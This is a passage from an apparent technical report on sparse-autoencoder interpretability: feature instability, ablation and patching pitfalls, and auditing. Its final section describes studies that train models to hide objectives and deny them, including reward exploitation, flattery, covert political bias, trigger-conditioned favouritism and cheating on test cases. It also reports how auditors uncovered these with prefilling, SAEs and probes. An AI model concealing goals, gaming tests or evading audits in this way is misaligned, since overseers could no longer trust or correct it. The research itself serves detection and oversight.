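Reconstruction-trained dictionaries differ between seeds for other reasons too. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, removing PC1 left the recurrence rate across whole dictionaries at 44 to 68%. Massive activations therefore explain which unstable features rank highest, but not most of the instability.

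More generally, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms in the text, but they still fell within low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds. Dictionaries trained with different seeds can thus find the same subspace but divide it into different features.

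The tiles have huge ablation effects, but they are only about 1% of active features, too few to change the general pattern. PC1 is also an extreme case of a recurring subspace. It has one dimension, and every dictionary reconstructs it, but each uses different features.

### Penalising large strengths

TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate. In the example, an L1 penalty is 200 for the pair and 56 for a single feature along PC1. Delisle and Tan added a penalty of this kind to TopK training on GPT-2. Recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

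The example simplifies what happened, because the penalty did more than replace each group of tiles with one aligned feature. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per dictionary. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but they were now much more likely to recur.

Dictionaries with an ordinary ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty had top-50 recurrence of 95 to 100% in all eight models tested. This may help explain why the local dictionaries of Braun and colleagues, which also used an L1 penalty, looked so similar across seeds. Enlarging the dictionary does not solve the problem. When Delisle and Tan doubled its size, the typical number of tiles in GPT-2 stayed at about 64.

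### Training without the direction

Their other remedy is to subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the dictionary on what remains, and add the exact component back before the activation returns to the network. This preserves the network's attention sinks without requiring the dictionary to represent them. In the models where top features had recurred less often than average, top-50 recurrence rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

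Removing PC1 also frees active features for other uses. At the tokens with massive activations, ordinary dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions that leaned towards PC1. The Qwen dictionary used 27 of the 64 this way even on ordinary tokens. In Qwen, removing PC1 lowered the FVU outside it from 33.0% to 21.8%, and lowered the cross-entropy added by the dictionary by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065.

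Qwen improved far more than the other models, whose added cross-entropy fell by 0.6 to 10.6%. The method also passes on one extra number per token, the value along PC1. With the total held at 64 numbers per token, Qwen kept nearly all of its gain, but in a separate comparison GPT-2's cross-entropy was slightly higher than with the ordinary dictionary.

A researcher with an existing dictionary can leave out of the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9% of active features. The 50 most important remaining features recurred 77.5 to 96% of the time, almost as often as after retraining. Filtering the ranking this way doesn't improve the reconstruction, but it takes practically no extra work.

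### Gemma, Llama and released dictionaries

The two Gemma models, where PC1 held less of the variance than in any of the others, did not have the problem. Their top 50 features recurred 87% and 92% of the time, well above the 58% for their whole dictionaries. PC1's share also varies between layers of the same model. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where it was only 11%, top-50 recurrence was already 96%.

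Llama-3.1-8B fell in between. Its top 50 features recurred 40% or 56% of the time, depending on which features the researchers included in the ranking, compared with 66% for the whole dictionary. Delisle and Tan attribute this to the fact that Llama's massive activations occur almost entirely at a special marker that opens every passage. Without the first position, PC1's share falls from 97% to 3%. That can't be the full explanation, because PC1's share falls just as sharply in GPT-2, which has the problem in full. One difference is that Llama's first token is always the same marker, so its activation there is identical in every passage, while GPT-2's first token is an ordinary word.

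Removing PC1 also made the top features in Llama harder for a language model to explain and recognise. Their detection score fell from 0.84 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models, the score rose.

Total FVU is less misleading for most released dictionaries than for the ones in these experiments, because their developers normalise the activations or leave out the extreme tokens. The median ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. Even within Gemma Scope, the ratio reached 1.56 at a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, where one dictionary's FVU was 17.5% in total and 27.2% outside PC1.

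Leaving extreme tokens out of training can make a dictionary unreliable on those tokens. Qwen Scope, a collection of dictionaries for Qwen models, was trained without activations of extreme length. On ordinary tokens the ratio is about 1.03, but with every token included the median is 98.8. At one early layer, total FVU over all tokens exceeds 100%, which is worse than guessing a constant. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 dictionary without the extreme tokens, and substituting its reconstructions at every token raised the model's cross-entropy to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an ordinary dictionary. A circuit mapper can use such a dictionary safely only by substituting its reconstructions at ordinary tokens and keeping the original activations at the extreme ones.

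### Necessary but nearly constant

The network uses massive activations to build attention sinks, but their exact values matter less than their presence. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the two massive activations in LLaMA2-13B to zero, its perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they instead set the activations to their averages over other passages, perplexity stayed at 4.88.

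Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on the whole of PC1. They replaced each token's value along it with the average over all tokens, or with the average for tokens at the same position in a passage. The latter keeps a huge value at the first token but removes differences between passages. The table gives the model's cross-entropy:

| Model | Original | Average over all tokens | Average for that position |
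|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In the first three models, position supplies nearly everything the network needs from PC1. This agrees with Braun and colleagues' finding that swapping values along GPT-2's layer 10 direction after the first token had little effect. Qwen is the clear exception. PC1 holds 99.7% of Qwen's variance even without first tokens, so there must be massive activations elsewhere in the passage, and an average for each position would put them in the wrong places. Dismissing PC1 when mapping Qwen's circuits because of the GPT-2 result would be a serious mistake.

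High variance doesn't make the direction informative either. In the GPT-2-like example, the value is either 3,000 or zero, and knowing which gives about a tenth of a bit per token. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to detect sentiment, topic and emotion from activations. The classifiers were right 38 to 40% of the time with PC1 alone, not much better than guessing, and 79 to 86% of the time with the full activation. Removing PC1 from the full activation made almost no difference. PC1 can carry information, though. In Llama, a linear model could explain 55% of the variance in how surprising the next token was, and removing PC1 reduced that to 19%.

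The size of a massive activation is also partly an incidental result of training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that turning off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, raised the largest value from 3,818 to 12,275 without improving the model. An extra normalisation step cut it to 520, while attention sinks remained equally common and predictions improved slightly. Reconstruction loss squares these differences, so tripling the value in the GPT-2-like example would raise PC1's share of the variance from 96.9% to 99.6%. The dictionary's FVU would fall by almost nine tenths even if the dictionary described everything else as before.

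## Testing whether the network uses a feature

Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B ruins its predictions, while replacing them with their averages changes almost nothing. Zeroing tests whether the network needs a value to be present, and averaging tests whether it needs the value to vary across inputs. A researcher who ran only one test could easily report that the network depends on these activations or that it doesn't use them, according to which test they chose.

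Researchers commonly use four tests to sort features into used and unused. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs an activation as $\hat{x}$, and one of its features has strength $f$ and direction $d$. Each test changes only that feature:

| Test | New activation | Source of the new value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $\hat{x} - f d$ | Zero |
| Resampling | $\hat{x} + (f' - f)\,d$ | An unrelated passage |
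| Patching | $\hat{x} + (f' - f)\,d$ | A passage that differs in one chosen property |
| Steering | $\hat{x} + \alpha d$ | The researcher's choice of $\alpha$ |

In the narrowest sense, a network uses a feature if the feature affects its behaviour on ordinary inputs. Zero ablation and resampling both test this, but resampling misses the network's dependence on a value that never varies. Zero ablation can also mislead when features cancel one another, as the features that reconstruct a high-variance direction do. Patching tests the more specific claim that a direction carries a particular property, by checking whether the output changes to match the property's new value.

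Steering mainly shows whether later weights read a direction, which is a weaker condition. A large $\alpha$ can produce an activation unlike any the network normally computes. The remaining sense of "use" covers features that would affect the output on some other input. The four tests can reveal such a feature only if the researcher happens to try that input.

### A patch that works through a dormant direction

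A direction can pass a patching test without carrying the property in ordinary runs, even though patching looks like the most demanding of these tests because the output has to change in a predicted way. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda show how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They call a direction causally disconnected if no value along it changes the output, and dormant if it hardly affects the output at its usual values but would at others.

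An example with two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, shows the problem. Suppose $h_1$ equals the network's input $x$, but later weights multiply it by 0. $h_2$ is always zero, and later weights multiply it by 2. A separate connection carries $x$ past both neurons, so the output is $x + 2h_2$, which always equals $x$.

Now patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations are $(5,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so the patched activation is

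$$(1,0) + \big[v\cdot(5,0) - v\cdot(1,0)\big]\,v = (1,0) + (2,2) = (3,2).$$

| What the researcher patches | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| $h_1$ alone | (5, 0) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both neurons | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The direction $v$ | (3, 2) | 5 |

In an ordinary run, $h_1$ and $h_2$ contribute nothing to the output, yet the patch gives 5, as we would expect if $v$ carried the input. This happens because the patch moves half of the variation in $h_1$ into $h_2$, where it affects the output. Replacing both neurons reveals the problem, because it produces an activation that the network actually computes.

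Running more tests on $v$ wouldn't reveal that it is misleading, because they all move the activation along $v$. Setting the component along $v$ to zero changes $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,-0.5)$ and the output from 1 to 0, so zero ablation makes $v$ look necessary. Steering along $v$ also changes the output.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal indicating which name to avoid, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP layer in between seemed to contribute very little.

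They then used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the model's output as intended. They ran it on the 3,072 neurons of the layer 8 MLP and, separately, on the residual stream after that layer. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space are causally disconnected from that output.

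The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. A reduction of 100% makes the names equally likely on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
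| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the MLP direction had a substantial effect, but patching every neuron in the layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. This pattern matches the two-neuron example. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching it gave a result consistent with patching the whole stream, so it probably carries the signal. Here, "disconnected" meant only that the heads known to read the signal did not read that part.

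*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also reports that the method found a direction with an even stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they fitted directions to 40 pairs of facts. Patching along one of these directions could make the model give one landmark's location for another, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part.

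They expect the problem to be common wherever an unused MLP layer lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer receives the information, so some direction among its neurons will usually track it. Its output weights can write almost any direction into the stream, so another direction among its neurons can produce the one that the later component reads. Adding these two neuron directions gives a direction like $v$.

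This matters for dictionaries trained on MLP neurons, such as those of Bricken and colleagues. The danger is smaller in the residual stream, where no connection skips past the activation. But output training, like distributed alignment search, rewards a direction for its effect, regardless of how the network produces that effect. The KL-only dictionaries in GPT-2 small also moved later activations far from their original values.

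### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose team developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a faithful direction can easily have a disconnected part. Inputs make activations vary in many ways, and that variation need not all lie along directions that later weights read.

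They illustrate this with the original version of the example, which treats the separate connection as a third neuron, $h_3 = x$. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and by their calculation, patching 5 into 1 along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject $h_3$.

However, the calculation leaves the remainder at a length of about 0.45, although the definition of a patch requires a direction of length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the remainder to length one would increase the discrepancy, but the patch then gives exactly 5, so $h_3$ passes. The misleading direction passes too, because its remainder also points along $(0,2,1)$, the only direction the output weights read. This small network therefore shows neither that the test is too strict nor that it works.

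Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They regard a direction that switches 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, and note that a model's preference can halve without changing its answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* defends measuring the change in preference by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components with effects of this size could together change the prediction. Wu and colleagues also object that the factual experiment fits a direction to one pair of facts and tests it on the same pair, which risks overfitting.

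Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this objection and the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. That version still calls the effect an illusion, but says it appears strongest when a method overfits a small dataset. It recommends working in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

The whole-layer patch is the best evidence for the original interpretation, because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides a direction into parts. One could still argue that the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel each other out. Makelov, Lange and Nanda consider this possible but unlikely, since many MLP layers would then have to contain such a pair. Either way, it would be wrong to report that this layer normally passes on the name signal.

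### Testing a whole dictionary on a known task

The same task can show what a dictionary leaves out. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, replace activations in GPT-2's name circuit in two ways:

$$x \leftarrow \hat{x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \leftarrow \bar{x} + (x - \hat{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over the task's sentences. The left replacement tests whether the reconstruction is sufficient for the task. The right one removes the reconstruction but keeps the dictionary's error. If the model still prefers the right name more than it does with the average alone, the error contains information that the model can use.

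For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from labels. Its feature for the name "Mary", for example, is the average activation on sentences in which Mary is the right answer, minus the overall average. Some SAEs trained on sentences from the task let them edit the names about as effectively as this labelled dictionary did. Building a labelled dictionary requires someone to identify the relevant properties in advance, which an auditor often can't do.

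### Effects that change with the context

A feature can affect the output every time it is active without having a consistent effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how all the logits changed each time. They compared the reconstruction without the feature to the full reconstruction, so that the dictionary's error was not counted in the feature's effect.

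They studied three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One group of features came from a task about which country a city is in. The other came from tasks in which the prompt supplies the answer, such as finding an earlier sequence of random words and copying the word that followed it. For each task of this second kind, they built 50,000 examples from 1,000 prompt templates or contexts.

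In all three SAEs, few features changed the logits in the same direction across contexts. The features for countries more often had effects confined to a few directions, while the effects of the copying features were mostly diffuse. That makes sense if removing a copying feature lowers the logit of whichever word the model should copy, because that word changes with the prompt.

Averaging logit changes across prompts can hide a feature that affects a different word in each prompt. Suppose removing the feature lowers only the right word's logit, by 2, in each of 100 prompts, and every prompt has a different right word. The average change for each word is only 0.02. Anyone who averages the logit changes before measuring their size may conclude that the feature is unused, although it mattered in every prompt. Averaging each prompt's KL divergence avoids this, because KL divergences are never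 negative and so can't cancel.

The comparison between the two groups is less certain than the general result. Hoang and colleagues selected the country features partly by intervening on them, but selected the copying features by how regularly they were active. Some of the difference in consistency could come from these different selection methods. The groups also differ in size. For the TopK SAE, 1,167 country features were active in enough contexts to analyse, while the copying task supplied only 5 features.

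### Features for single words

Features that respond to a single word are easier to test, because the researcher knows which logit to watch. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six models. For the ablations, they selected features whose directions pointed unusually clearly towards one word's embedding. Removing these features lowered that word's logit in 178 of the 208 layers tested, after they corrected for the number of tests.

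A layer's average effect can be significant even if most of its features matter little. Content nouns made up 52% of the features in the breakdown by word type. Removing a content-noun feature changed the word's logit by −0.063 on average, and by more than 0.1 in either direction in only 13% of cases. For number features, the average change was −0.522, and 58% changed the logit by more than 0.1.

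Removing a feature in an early layer disrupted the layers that followed, while removing one in a late layer changed the output more directly. Cho and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.97 between depth and necessity in the Gemma 2 models. Part of this pattern is almost built into the models, since GPT-2 and Gemma use the same matrix to embed words and compute logits. Late in these models, subtracting a vector that resembles a word's embedding will lower that word's logit unless something compensates.

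The result also depended on the dictionary. With LlamaScope dictionaries, the word's rank returned to within a factor of two of its original value 96 to 98% of the time. On the same base model, the network compensated much less well for losing features from other collections of dictionaries. The activation function alone did not explain the difference, so Cho and colleagues suspect the way the dictionaries were trained. A feature may therefore look unused only because other features supply the same information.

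### Good reconstructions that gave poor control

In two scientific models, a good reconstruction did not give researchers features they could use to control the output. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied AION-1, a model that receives images of galaxies and a map of where a telescope survey detected objects. Moving the map by 25 pixels without changing the image typically reduced the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness in one colour band by 79%.

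He then tried to restore the estimate by steering. The simplest direction was the difference between the average activation with the correct map and the average with the displaced one. In the main experiment, adding it recovered 46% of the lost brightness, compared with 5% for a random vector of the same length. Doubling the strength raised recovery to 89%, but the random vector then reached 66%, so most of the recovery no longer depended on which direction was added.

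In a separate comparison, Kendiukhov tested 15 dictionaries that differed in size, sparsity and random seed. Their recovery ranged from 26% to 75%, and changing only the seed could change it by 18 percentage points. Thirteen of the 15 did worse than the difference in averages, and reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would steer well. The comparison covered only one behaviour of one model, but it shows that a test with a single seed could have supported either conclusion about dictionaries.

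Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested more carefully whether a feature was unused in the neutrino model, whose dictionary reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. When they removed a feature for bright, clean events, the error in the estimated direction changed by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated features that were active about as often. Replacing the entire activation with its average moved the estimate by about 56 degrees. Inserting the feature into other events had no effect either, and the removal result held for dictionaries from all four seeds.

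Removing the same feature changed the output that predicts the size of the error, multiplying one plus the predicted error in degrees by about 1.36. Removing a family of 194 related features multiplied that quantity by about 2.2. In three of the four seeds, removing the family barely changed the estimated direction. In the fourth, the family included a feature that the reconstruction relied on heavily, and removing the family changed the direction by about 10 degrees.

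Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained dictionaries to preserve the estimated direction. The two trained only to do this had no feature for bright, clean events. Their best candidate separated such events from dim, noisy ones with a score of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Two that also had a reconstruction term kept the feature, with scores of 0.87 and 0.88, but it still had no effect on the direction. Training only to preserve the direction discarded information that could be useful for another output.

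Ablation can also make a feature's role look simpler than it is. One feature was more active, on average, in brighter events, and removing it raised the directional error by 15.0 degrees on bright events. But making it stronger than normal also increased the error. The network needed the feature near its usual value, but the test provided no evidence that it used that value as a measure of brightness.

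### Information for later tokens

In a language model, attention can carry information from one token to many later ones, so a feature may have no effect on the next prediction and still matter fifty tokens later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways a computation can help with later tokens. With pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something for the next token that also happens to help with later ones.

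The researchers compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, which doesn't reward the model for pre-caching, or computing something at one token only because it helps with later predictions. They found little pre-caching in GPT-2, but it mattered more in larger models, so a result from GPT-2 small may understate the problem in the models that auditors care about.

Later work suggests that predicting future tokens from an activation isn't a reliable way to find pre-cached features. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps from Gemma 2's activations to tokens several places ahead. The features most associated with pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that directly served the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead, but pre-cached features may still be useful, because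 later layers may use them in ways a linear map doesn't capture.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on artificial grammars held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held comparatively more about later steps. These measurements are statistical, so testing whether the models rely on this information would still require an intervention.

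For ablation, the remedy is to remove the feature at one token $t$ and add up the effects on that prediction and the later ones:

$$D_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_s \parallel p_s^{\text{ablated}}\big).$$

A researcher who looks only at $s=t$ will miss delayed effects. Averaging over the passage can also hide them, so it helps to record the largest single effect too. Output training on whole passages includes delayed effects, because changing an early activation can alter later predictions, but it gives them little weight when they are rare.

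### What a negative result can support

The strongest claims that a direction is unused come from the weights. If only one matrix reads a set of neurons, any direction that matrix sends to zero is unused on every input. In GPT-2 small, this is true of at least three quarters of the dimensions of each MLP layer's neuron activations. Researchers can rarely make the same argument about the residual stream, because many layers read it.

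An experiment can support only a narrower claim, about the inputs, outputs and range of values that the researcher tested. If $n$ independent inputs of the same kind show no effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about $3/n$ of all inputs of that kind would show one. After 10,000 inputs, an effect on one input in 5,000 is still quite possible. No number of ordinary inputs can rule out an effect from a rare trigger that they don't contain.

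The high-variance direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 small is still a good example of a direction the network barely uses. Braun and colleagues replaced its values at every token after the first, so the small change they measured would include delayed effects within a passage. However, they tested this only on ordinary web text.

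## Auditing models trained to conceal something

An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a model usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to act on a secret they chose and to deny it, then testing whether an auditor who doesn't know the secret can find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers and to hide that objective, then gave it to teams of people to audit. Some teams had black-box access, so they could only send prompts and read the replies, while others had white-box access, which includes the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. That count doesn't show how much SAEs helped, because it measures the people and all of their tools together. Once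 people know the answer, they also can't repeat the audit without one of the tools to see what difference it made. Later studies therefore use language models as auditors, which can run the same audit many times with different tools.

### Three secrets and a small auditor

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model:

- A word-game model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear anywhere in its training data.
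- A gender model answers as though the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man), but claims not to know if the user asks. The female version, for example, recommends the daily iron intake for women.
- An instruction model obeys an encoded order in the prompt, such as an order to reply in Polish, but refuses to decode it. The code is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

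The auditor was a smaller language model. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and the output of one tool. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored each guess at the instruction by how closely it matched the instruction's meaning, and only the best guess counted.

For the SAE tool, Cywiński and colleagues used public dictionaries made for the original models, before anyone had planted a secret. They ranked the features at selected tokens by

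$$\text{score}_i = \bar f_i \,\log \frac{1}{d_i},$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength at those tokens and $d_i$ is the share of tokens in ordinary text on which it is active. A feature with strength 10 that is active on 1% of tokens scores 46, while one with strength 30 that is active on 90% scores only 3. The auditor then saw either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens whose embeddings were most similar to their directions.

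The table shows how well the auditor did when the prompt asked for the secret outright. Guessing the gender at random would score 50.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| With SAE feature descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| With SAE feature tokens | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| With the logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| With the tokens most similar to the activation | 3 | 52 | 58 |
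| With a prefilled reply | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| With a prefilled user's turn | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The logit lens applies the network's final matrix to an activation from a middle layer, to see which tokens already score highest. Prefilling needs no access to the internals. The auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. The auditor can also write the opening of the user's next message and have the model complete that.

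SAE descriptions did better than any other white-box tool at finding the gender. On a separate set of ordinary questions they scored 85, but only 50 when Cywiński and colleagues took the features from the original model, so the signal came from the planted secret. For the encoded instruction, comparing the raw activation with token embeddings, which needs no dictionary, worked better than the SAE. Prefilling did best overall.

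The two SAE rows present the same dictionaries in different ways. For gender, one scored 87 and the other 61, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a dictionary has lost the secret. The features may contain it in a form that the auditor can't use.

### Fifty-six models

*AuditBench* covers many more secrets, with 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one behaviour each, using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives 56 models in total. One method trains on rewritten answers to prompts that had drawn out a confession. The other also penalises the original confessions, and its models confessed less.

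The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could hold long conversations with each model and then make ten guesses, and it ran 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The SAE tool used activations from 50 general investigative prompts and returned the 50 strongest features at each token. Another language model discarded tokens whose features had no common theme.

The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. In the best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. With this help, asking the model to continue raw text raised success to 58.0%, and prefilling its replies raised it to 51.6%. Without the helper, these methods did no better than chat.

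The usefulness of white-box tools varied with how the models had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools succeeded 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 40.2% for chat. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat on average.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. On one of these models, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. Features for AI governance and criticism of government systems led it to ask about the right subject. But with several other tools, the auditor succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

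In another case, the SAE found relevant information that the auditor failed to use. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. This would still count as a failure for SAEs in the success rate.

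Every white-box tool did worse when the behaviour had a trigger. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the auditor find this. That isn't surprising for SAEs, because general prompts are unlikely to activate whatever distinguishes Anthropic researchers. When a tool had the model write users' messages, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

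These results apply mainly to one base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops during ordinary training. A more important limitation for this report is that neither *AuditBench* nor the secret-knowledge study tried an output-trained dictionary. Both used ready-made SAEs, which researchers normally train on reconstruction loss.

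### Classifiers that skip the dictionary

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each input by a learned weight and adds the results. The inputs can be the numbers in the raw activation or the strengths of a dictionary's features. Comparing the two probes helps show whether the dictionary has made the relevant information easier or harder to use.

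In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts not used in training. The SAEs did worse than the probes, which performed very well and used little compute. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority partly because of this result.

Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but the researchers couldn't consistently improve results by adding SAEs to other methods. SAEs also seemed promising for detecting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results.

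There are two ways a dictionary could cause this. It might lose the information. If a probe on the raw activation uses weights $w$, its score splits into

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e .$$

A probe on the features can always reproduce $w \cdot \hat{x}$ by giving each feature the weight $w \cdot d_i$, but it may not be able to reproduce $w \cdot e$, which depends on the dictionary's error. The probe could also lose accuracy if the dictionary keeps the information but spreads it over many features, some of which stop tracking harmful intent when the prompts change. We can't tell from lower accuracy alone which of these happened.

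Computing features from an activation can't add information about the activation. The hope was that a good dictionary would put each concept in one place, so that a probe could learn it from fewer examples. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say that SAE probes didn't consistently beat ordinary methods, even under difficult conditions. They also warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. They note that newer SAEs had improved on both reconstruction and added cross-entropy, so the warning seems to apply to output loss too.

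Probes don't replace dictionaries for every audit, because training a probe requires labelled examples. Someone must already suspect harmful intent, or a secret preference for Russia, to label examples of it. A dictionary gives the auditor a list of things to investigate without a prior suspicion.

### What lies outside the part a model can report

Some hidden knowledge may be in a part of the activation that the model can't put into words. The 2026 report by Gurnee and others that split concept vectors into two pieces, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigates this in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token $a$ in the vocabulary, the researchers calculate a direction in the activation at a given layer:

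$$v_a = \text{row } a \text{ of } \; W_U\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_t}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $h_{\text{final},\,t'}$ is the final activation at the same token or a later one, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into logits. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Moving the activation along $v_a$ tends to make the model more likely to output $a$, immediately or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, and use "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions.

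The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the activations' variance at any layer. Most of the SAE features that the researchers examined lay outside it, and these mainly handled low-level syntax and bookkeeping. The model could still do a great deal with the remainder. After heavy removal of the strongest J-space directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that require an unspoken intermediate step.

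Experiments on line breaks show that the network can use information outside the J-space. When researchers asked Claude to continue a passage with lines of similar length, it broke its own lines at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. Replacing any J-space counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width instead, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The results were similar across eleven passages.

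Information can also be in the J-space without being used for the task. While Claude continued a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space. Swapping it for "French" had no effect on the continuation, which stayed in Spanish. But when Claude had to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

The concepts a model could report differ from what it uses, and training a dictionary on output loss doesn't exactly target either. The Jacobian lens averages a direction's effect over many contexts, while output loss depends on the squared effect in each. Suppose a direction raises a word's logit by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens gives it no weight for that word, but its average squared effect is 9, so training on output loss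 would favor keeping it.

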